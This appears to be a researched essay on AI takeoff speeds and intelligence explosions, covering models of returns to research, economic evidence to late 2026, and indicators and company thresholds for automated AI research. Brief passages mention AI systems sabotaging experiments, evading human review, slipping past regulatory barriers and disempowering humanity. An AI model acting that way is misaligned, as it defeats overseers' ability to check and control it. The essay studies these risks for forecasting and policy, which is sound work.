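The distance might be short because a job's tasks are so intertwined that an AI able to take over a fifth of them without years of reorganisation is already close to being able to do the whole job. It might be long because AI has strengths that people lack, such as vast memory and unlimited patience, which could let it automate many tasks long before it can do the rest. Machines have already automated most of the work done in 1700, when most workers farmed, without coming close to automating everything.

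Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Suppose two futures both reach superintelligence in 2035. In one, AI matters little until 2034 and then improves suddenly. In the other, it improves steadily and is doing a fifth of all office work by 2030. AI has larger effects in the second future, the slow takeoff, at every date before 2035.

Yudkowsky objects that this comparison fixes the year of superintelligence, which is itself in dispute. Those who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect the largest effects to be further from today. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that a slow takeoff may instead bring superintelligence sooner, because if AI improves smoothly, companies can use it to develop more AI from early on rather than only near the end. Both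 guesses about timing are reasonable, and calling a takeoff "slow" doesn't imply either one.

The essay recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Some readers objected that even "smooth" sounds reassuring. One described a case in which the first transformative AI needs about a third as much training compute as superintelligence, so the two might arrive only a year apart even though progress could be perfectly smooth. Several readers preferred to drop the adjectives, state a start and an end, and say whether takeoff would last days, months or years.

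### The economic test in 2026

World output has been growing by roughly 3 per cent a year, or about 13 per cent over four years, while Christiano's four-year doubling requires 100 per cent. No plausible error in the statistics could explain that gap, so neither of his doublings has happened.

The AI industry itself is growing at a very different pace. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources for its figure, which would be more than three times the company's 2025 revenue. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company had passed that level by the end of July. Neither figure is certain, but together they come to about $135 billion a year, little more than a thousandth of world output. Davidson estimates that automating just 1 per cent of cognitive tasks with AI would add about $500 billion a year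 to the economy, though he notes that AI may contribute more than its sellers earn.

Spending on data centres is larger than these sales. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly to expand computing capacity (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). They invested $410 billion the year before. The increase equals about 0.3 per cent of world output. Building a data centre counts as output even if its AI never does anything useful, so a small rise in growth during a construction boom would be weak evidence of takeoff.

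Ordinary firms are adopting AI more gradually. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) and *AI and Employment* by Alex Tabarrok (2026). *The state of AI in 2026* by McKinsey (2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

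### Why output can lag behind capability

Early in a takeoff, economic growth can look almost normal because AI is still a tiny share of the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output then rises by 3.4 per cent in the first year, 4.9 in the second, 12 in the third, 44 in the fourth and 145 in the fifth. The economy is only 75 per cent larger after four years, then more than doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. These numbers are invented, and no industry could keep up such growth for long without running short of chips, power and customers.

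What people buy also matters, because even enormous progress in one part of the economy adds little once most of the remaining costs are in other parts. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost 55 per cent of what they used to, and people can afford about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, they can still afford only about twice as much.

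Putting AI to work also takes time. Davidson separates a *capabilities takeoff*, in what AI can do, from an *impact takeoff*, in what it changes. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that could do them all. He expects about ten years between AI actually doing 20 per cent of tasks and doing more than 95 per cent, provided that people keep it under control. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and companies that AI threatens to replace will try to block it, and many people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems with a good safety record.

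AI companies may add to the delay by using their best models to speed up their own research rather than to serve customers. The economy could then change very suddenly once a company decides to sell what it has built. Davidson also thinks a highly capable AI might get past some of the barriers, for example by persuading regulators with good arguments. He therefore treats his ten-year estimate as tentative.

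Yudkowsky draws a harsher conclusion from the same delays. He notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time goes on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He expects this to continue until some AI is powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is an overrated measure because people could lose their chance to influence the outcome well before growth accelerates. Davidson estimated a chance of about 15 per cent that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI had added $3 trillion a year to the economy.

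So a real acceleration in world output would be strong evidence that a takeoff had begun. The absence of one is mainly evidence against an impact takeoff, and much weaker evidence about capabilities.

### The definitions applied to late 2026

Davidson's definition is the hardest to apply, because nobody has measured what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate. The sales figures suggest far less than 20 per cent, but they reflect only what customers have adopted so far. For AI research, another clue is how much progress has sped up. Davidson guessed in 2023 that automating 20 per cent of its cognitive tasks would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and that automating 40 per cent would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic. If AI caused all of that speed-up and Davidson's guesses are right, both of which are uncertain, takeoff within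 AI research has already started at Anthropic.

Whether Bostrom's definition applies depends on how strictly one reads "human level". Naam's finding that agents are reliable only on fairly short everyday tasks suggests that AI has not reached human level in the strict sense, though someone with a less demanding definition of AGI might say that AI has already reached it.

| Definition | Start | End | Late 2026 | Main reason |
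|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Strong superintelligence | Not started, or undecidable if "human level" is loose | Agents remain unreliable at much ordinary work |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson's "foom" | One small project begins to improve its AI very rapidly | That AI outdoes the rest of the world | Not started | Several companies have models of similar strength |
| Christiano | None stated; output must double in four years for a "slow" takeoff | First one-year doubling of world output | Not started | World output grows by about 3% a year |
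| Cotra | AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in physical technology | Technology centuries ahead of today's | Not started | Scientists still do much of this work |
| Davidson, whole economy | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | Undecidable | Nobody has measured the share; sales suggest it is well below 20% |
| Davidson, AI research only | AI could automate 20% of research tasks | AI could automate 100% | Undecidable, possibly started | The speed-up at Anthropic fits, but its cause is uncertain |
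| Davidson, impact | AI actually does 20% of economic tasks | AI does more than 95% | Not started | AI sales are about a thousandth of world output |

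## When the feedback sustains itself

Once AI does all the research on its own software, progress keeps accelerating only if the automated workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

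If each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the two copies write the next three papers in six weeks, and each later doubling is quicker than the one before. The time per doubling stays constant only if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

### The model and three cases

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Let C be cumulative research effort, which is all the research that people and AI have done so far. In suitable units, the model is

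S = C^r

The exponent r, the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. When AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S:

new effort per month = k × S

Here k is a constant. To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore starts from a C that is 2^(1/r) times as large as at the start of the last one, and it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. Twice as much AI labour is now available to supply that effort, so

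length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

In the table, the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. It guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two, because AI could then supply as much labour as millions of top researchers.

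| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 35% longer | The same | 11% shorter |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 9.9 months | 5 months | 4.0 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 91 years | 20 months | 8.3 months |

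Progress that eventually fizzles out can still be very fast at first. Even at r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under ten months. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the yearly gains of the best AI systems at the time of writing, from better software and more hardware combined. But these gains would come when AI could already do all the research.

r is very unlikely to be exactly 1. Forethought suggests that people might still hold progress near a constant pace by tightening restrictions when it seems too fast and relaxing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did during the Covid pandemic.

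At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to 9.2 months, after which the model gives infinite efficiency. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and r falls towards zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings. In the model, these would take 9.1 months in total, and the last would take eight hours. Nobody could currently train and test a new frontier model in eight hours, so the acceleration would probably break down well before the last doubling.

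The power law is an assumption, with some support from other technologies. The costs of solar panels and transistors, for example, fell steadily for decades as cumulative production grew. But Forethought acknowledges that AI research may follow a different rule.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord examines the assumption that improvements feed back immediately. In many models of self-improvement, the rate of progress is k × A^p, where A measures AI's capability. The model above has this form, with p = 2 − 1/r. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time.

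In reality, AI has to finish an improvement before it can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and the first four are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as capable as their predecessors. After a year, AI would be 32,768 times as capable as at the start. Growth would be far faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every future date, because only a finite number of generations could have been built by then.

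Growth could become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, as in Chalmers's example of computers that keep doubling in speed. If the generations instead took one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit.

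Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains from doing so would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also improved. He therefore considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened each generation, then settle into much faster but steady exponential growth, and finally level off.

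Forethought is more optimistic that the rounds could keep getting shorter. If training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

This matters less for Chan and colleagues' definition, which requires only that years of progress fit into months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. On Ord's analysis, this is hard to achieve even in theory. But he warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year and many of the same dangers.

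### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by looking at the progress human researchers have made. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. For example, the median improvement across many kinds of algorithms was 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, used here as a rough measure of research effort, grew by around 7 per cent a year. Forethought therefore estimates r at about 4, though it treats this figure with particular caution.

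It puts more weight on a study of computer vision by Epoch AI. That study used the number of researchers as its measure of effort and found an r of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

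Forethought then adjusts these figures because they miss many gains that companies make after the main training, such as from giving a model better tools, and don't fully capture new abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones. It thinks that accounting for each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had access to more and more compute during past progress, whereas the model assumes a fixed stock of chips. It concludes that a software explosion is "at least decently likely". These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and together they affect the answer more than the original data do.

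Davidson's earlier estimate of r for computer hardware was even higher, about 7, but no explosion followed because engineers still did most of the research.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that all such estimates rest on weak data. For language models, two reasonable measures of effort put r on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. When they measured effort by published papers, their central estimate was above 1. They then used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models improved about threefold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, these figures give an r of 0.96.

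Neither measure captures all the relevant work. Language models use *residual connections*, a way of passing information directly between distant layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision. OpenAI also benefits from academic research that it doesn't pay for. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. The output data are limited too, because researchers have only an average growth rate for software efficiency and have to assume that progress was steady.

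Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the model still works so far outside the conditions it was designed for. Economists developed it to study whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion might increase the workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so a large enough workforce could make years of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones.

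It is also unclear how to measure intelligence. A million copies of a weak AI might never discover what one brilliant researcher would, so making AI more intelligent could be worth much more than making more copies of it. That would effectively raise r. But intelligence itself may have grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case a model that tracked intelligence would have a lower r.

Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. It could also test whether discoveries from small training runs still help in large ones, though few organisations can afford a frontier-sized test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would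 make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

More recently, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded from their own economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. At r = 1.2, for example, progress still accelerates even though each doubling takes 78 per cent more effort than the last.

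### When research also needs chips

So far, the model has assumed that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. But researchers also need compute for experiments. Suppose research output is proportional to

labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra uses with equal weights, so a = 0.5. If the stock of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency speeds up research by a factor of only 2^a. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if a × r is above 1. With a = 0.5 and r = 1.2, the product is 0.6, so progress slows.

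| Importance of compute | a | r needed for acceleration | Each doubling at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | Above 1 | 11% shorter |
| Counts as much as labour | 1/2 | Above 2 | 26% longer |
| Counts twice as much as labour | 1/3 | Above 3 | 41% longer |
| Extra labour is useless without more compute | 0 | No value is high enough | 78% longer |

Ho and Whitfill put *a* at about one third. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly match its contribution to output, and they guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of AI companies' research spending. This cuts each of their estimates of *r* to about a third of its original value, below the threshold. Forethought's more favourable conclusion depends on compute being much less of a constraint.

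Forethought gives several reasons for thinking so. If better algorithms let researchers train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. In the formula, if the compute needed for each experiment falls as quickly as software improves, the amount of useful experimentation grows along with AI labour and the condition is again r above 1. AI could also catch bugs before experiments start, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from each result.

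Using less compute per experiment helps only if small experiments are informative. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute, which supports Forethought's view. But if the important discoveries appear only in experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the number of chips still limits how many experiments a company can run. In an earlier study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, labour could substitute for compute, but Ho and Whitfill report that assuming important discoveries require such large experiments reversed this result, and extra labour was then of little use unless compute grew too.

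Other evidence suggests that compute is a tighter constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop raising capabilities once training compute stopped growing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, the historical record doesn't show what they would find with a fixed stock of chips.

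### Why partial automation can speed progress without sustaining it

AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. If AI does half of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, research goes ten times as fast. A better AI then speeds up research further only if it can take over some of the remaining tasks, because people still do those at their own speed. Human labour doesn't grow when software improves, so the feedback stops if AI can't take over those tasks.

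In the model, a one-time boost also wears off. Suppose research effort was already growing threefold a year, roughly the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume, and new AI tools suddenly double what researchers get done. Cumulative effort at first grows twice as fast, so software improves twice as fast. But researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner. If effort keeps growing threefold a year from its new level, after six months progress is only 1.4 times as fast as it was before the tools, and after a year only 1.2 times. To keep progress at twice the old rate, AI's contribution has to keep growing, or companies have to add people and compute faster than they used to.

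AI's contribution can grow for a while as it takes over more tasks. The speed of research doubles when AI's share of the work rises from half to three quarters, and doubles again when it rises to seven eighths. During this period, progress could accelerate much as it would in an explosion. It would stop accelerating if AI failed to master the last few tasks, or if experiments became the bottleneck.

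Cunningham and colleagues call a similar pattern a "growth spurt", which happens when AI can improve only some of the algorithms involved in building a model. If those algorithms use half the computing power, making them infinitely efficient only halves the total. Some also have little room left to improve. Code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Such gains come most easily where AI can quickly check whether a change worked, so rapid progress there is little evidence of whether AI can also improve the rest.

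### The strength of today's loop

Rather than wait for full automation, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They multiply the strengths of its three links:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

Each link in the feedback loop is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the elasticities is above 1.

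The paper sets the returns to research at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates the last link at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the feedback to sustain itself, the remaining link must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

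There is almost no direct evidence of how much a gain in AI capability raises effort, so the calculation relies on a survey of Anthropic's engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. The engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. A self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 per cent a point, which would have made them more than nine times as productive. The product of the three links is therefore about 0.6, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such an acceleration is not yet under way.

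They think the true figure is probably lower, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains and because their work is only one part of research. But the calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more chips and data. That economic loop could strengthen the feedback, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower.

Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the Noahpinion blog in September 2026, he wrote that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2 if the threshold is 1. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point. But he also expects returns to keep diminishing, so he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

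Different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers can explain most of this gap. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using that range instead of Anthropic's fourfold estimate gives a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28, close to Naam's figure. Both calculations predate METR's report on Anthropic and so don't include its evidence of faster progress there.

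An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last four accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last four would then have raised productivity by 28 per cent, well above the threshold, even though the average was 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point is probably rising, so their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

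Even a reliable measurement above the threshold would not show how long the acceleration could last. Ord points out that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because what happens later depends on returns at capability levels nobody has reached. He suggests also tracking how quickly those returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. Governments, he suggests, might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

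## What would count as evidence

An observation is evidence for an intelligence explosion only to the extent that it is more likely if an explosion is under way than if progress is merely fast. Progress can be merely fast even if AI does much of the research and has sped it up, as long as growing budgets, staff and computing power still determine its pace and the feedback from better AI to faster research does not compound.

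Bayes' rule expresses this as a calculation with odds, the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance, for example, means odds of 1 to 4.

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation in an explosion ÷ its probability if progress is merely fast)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance learns that AI writes most of a company's code. If that was 95 per cent likely in an explosion and 80 per cent likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the chance rises only to 23 per cent. If people were still writing most of the code, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent, so the absence of an indicator can be stronger evidence than its presence. An observation that was 60 per cent likely in an explosion and 6 per cent likely otherwise would raise the chance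 from 20 to 71 per cent.

Several indicators can also reflect a single change. When engineers get a better coding agent, both AI's share of the code and the engineers' reported productivity rise. Treating these increases as independent evidence counts the same improvement twice.

### Eight indicators

In the table, *uplift* is how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would if AI didn't help with the research.

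| Indicator | What an explosion predicts | What ordinary fast progress predicts | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The doubling time keeps shrinking | The doubling time holds steady, or shrinks once and then holds | Outside testers, for models they can use; companies, for all their models |
| AI's share of code | Nearly all of it | Also nearly all of it | Companies |
| Share of research led by AI | Rises to nearly all, including the choice of what to study | Rises, then stalls at work that needs human judgement | Companies |
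| Staff uplift | Keeps rising, by more with each new model | Rises, then levels off as the remaining human tasks hold people back | Companies; outsiders, through trials with volunteers |
| Progress multiplier | Grows from one generation of models to the next | Stays near 1, or settles at a higher level | Nobody directly; companies have the best data for an estimate |
| Slope of a capabilities index | Steepens again and again, even if compute grows no faster | Stays constant, steepens once, or steepens in step with compute | Anyone, for released models; companies, for all their models |
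| Research output per unit of compute | Rises ever faster, if software drives the explosion | Rises steadily, or falls as ideas get harder to find | Companies |
| Economic growth | Near normal at first, then far above any past rate unless bottlenecks hold it back | Near its old trend, perhaps with a lift from investment | Anyone, some months late |

AI's share of code is the least useful of the eight, because it would be almost the same in both cases. A shrinking doubling time for the time horizon is better evidence, but it could also occur without any feedback. Some forecasters expect horizons to grow superexponentially even if effective compute grows at a constant exponential rate. Lifland and colleagues add that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

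AI's share of research is hard to interpret as it approaches 100 per cent. If AI does its part almost instantly, an increase from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the pace of research, from 50 to 100 times the original, but hardly shows on a chart. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating one last human activity, such as setting the direction of research, could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

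A capabilities index measures how fast AI is improving, but its slope can't separate the effect of AI's help from that of a bigger budget. Research output per unit of compute helps to separate them. If a company's improvements keep coming faster while its stock of chips stays roughly the same, spending on chips doesn't explain the acceleration. However, this indicator covers only the software loop. An explosion that depended on AI-designed chips and robot-built factories might not raise output per unit of compute at all.

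Measuring the progress multiplier, the ratio of the actual pace of progress to the pace without AI's help, would answer the causal question. Nobody can observe the pace without AI's help, so every figure for the multiplier is an estimate.

Repeated acceleration also takes time to detect. Two models released at different times give one rate of improvement, and three give two rates to compare. Seeing the rate rise twice in a row requires at least four models, and more if the scores are noisy.

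### Metrics for automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from company records. The table lists seven of them, with reasons each could be misleading.

| Metric | What would suggest more automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone does best | Results depend on the tasks and on the people's skill |
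| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster each year | Better data or larger training runs can have the same effect |
| Researchers' time, as tracked by software | It shifts from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Use of compute | More goes to running AI inside the company, relative to serving customers | Customer demand changes too |
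| Compute's share of research spending | It rises | Chip prices, bigger training runs or waste can raise it |
| List of what AI may do without approval | It includes major steps, such as launching a training run | Actual practice may differ from the written rules |

The number of researchers could even rise as AI gets closer to replacing them. AI makes each person more valuable while some tasks still need people, so a company might hire more researchers until shortly before it needs none.

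The compute needed to reach a fixed score is also a flawed measure because gains in efficiency can depend on the size of the training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. A company that only trained larger models would therefore record a gain in efficiency without discovering anything. The measure can also improve without progress at the frontier, since the compute needed to score 50 per cent may fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 per cent.

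Most of the remaining metrics concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and how many of their errors get past human reviewers. These would matter greatly in an explosion, but they are only indirect evidence that one has begun. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, because one metric can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, a rise in the share of spending that goes to compute is more informative if we also know whether the extra compute went to training or to AI agents doing research.

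### Where the experts disagreed

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas.

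Participants often talked past one another because they imagined automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share, but the research yields too little for the gains to compound, and capabilities level off early.
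- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up only some activities, and the others limit the overall pace. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over existing tasks, further progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress may still be very rapid.

AI should write more code in all four scenarios, so that trend can't distinguish between them. AI's share of research should stall under Amdahl's law, but in a fizzle it should keep rising while capabilities flatten. In the expanding-pie scenario, researchers should keep finding new tasks for themselves. These differences may appear only late in the process.

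Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would settle the dispute in advance, because each group can explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. Similarly, one person sees AI taking over more tasks and expects each to speed up the next, while another replies that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner.

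Under Bayes' rule, a theory flexible enough to fit every possible result equally well gains no support from any of them. Both groups could avoid this problem by naming in advance a task that AI will or won't be able to do by a certain date.

The participants agreed that evidence was still worth collecting. They proposed tests of increasing difficulty, from engineering to conducting experiments, proposing ideas and leading a whole research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two levels, where results might improve only shortly before full automation. They therefore suggested measuring how quickly AI moves from each of the easier levels to the next. Inside companies, they would track how often people have to step in and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship.

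The participants also disagreed about how quickly automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought AI able to do such research would obviously be good at much else. Others thought it would first need costly data from each new field, or long periods of trial and error. In that case, economic growth could stay normal for some time after AI companies had automated their research. Measuring how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task would help decide who is right.

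### Thresholds set in advance

Some companies have already committed themselves to particular tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, AI can meet it in either of two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four requirements:

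- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or compute.
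- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of ordinary progress in one. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold in one year. If compute still grew only threefold that year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold.

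The February 2026 version of the policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

This threshold reflects two of the conditions for an explosion, that AI causes the speed-up and that progress will accelerate further. But it requires only that these conditions be plausible or likely, and two years of progress would still take twelve months. The threshold can also be declared met based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared it met in November 2026 because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

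OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their situation in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this could be either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or an improvement as large as a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

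Ordinary fast progress could easily produce a model at the High level, so reaching it would be weak evidence of an explosion. The Critical level is a much stricter test. At five times the old pace, two years of progress takes less than five months, which fits the idea of compressing years into months. But a steady fivefold pace would not show that each round of improvement was speeding up the next.

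The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones based on AI's abilities. Lifland and colleagues define an *Automated Coder* as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so outsiders might not notice when AI reached this milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thinks the milestone corresponds to a coding uplift of about 20, while the group's full model gives 32 in its median case. A later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, is AI that can do all AI research, including deciding which experiments to run, better than the best human researchers.

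An Automated Coder would not by itself be strong evidence of an explosion, because people might still do much of the other research at their own speed. A superhuman AI researcher would remove the human bottleneck, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still keep progress from accelerating.

### Early signs and late ones

A *leading indicator* changes before the thing it tracks, and a *lagging indicator* changes afterwards. Benchmarks of research ability can be leading indicators because AI becomes able to do a task before a company reorganises its work to use that ability. Scores on a capabilities index lag behind the research because developers must first build a discovery into a new model, then train and test the model.

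Such delays matter more during an explosion. If research is going ten times as fast as before, evidence that arrives six months late leaves out progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

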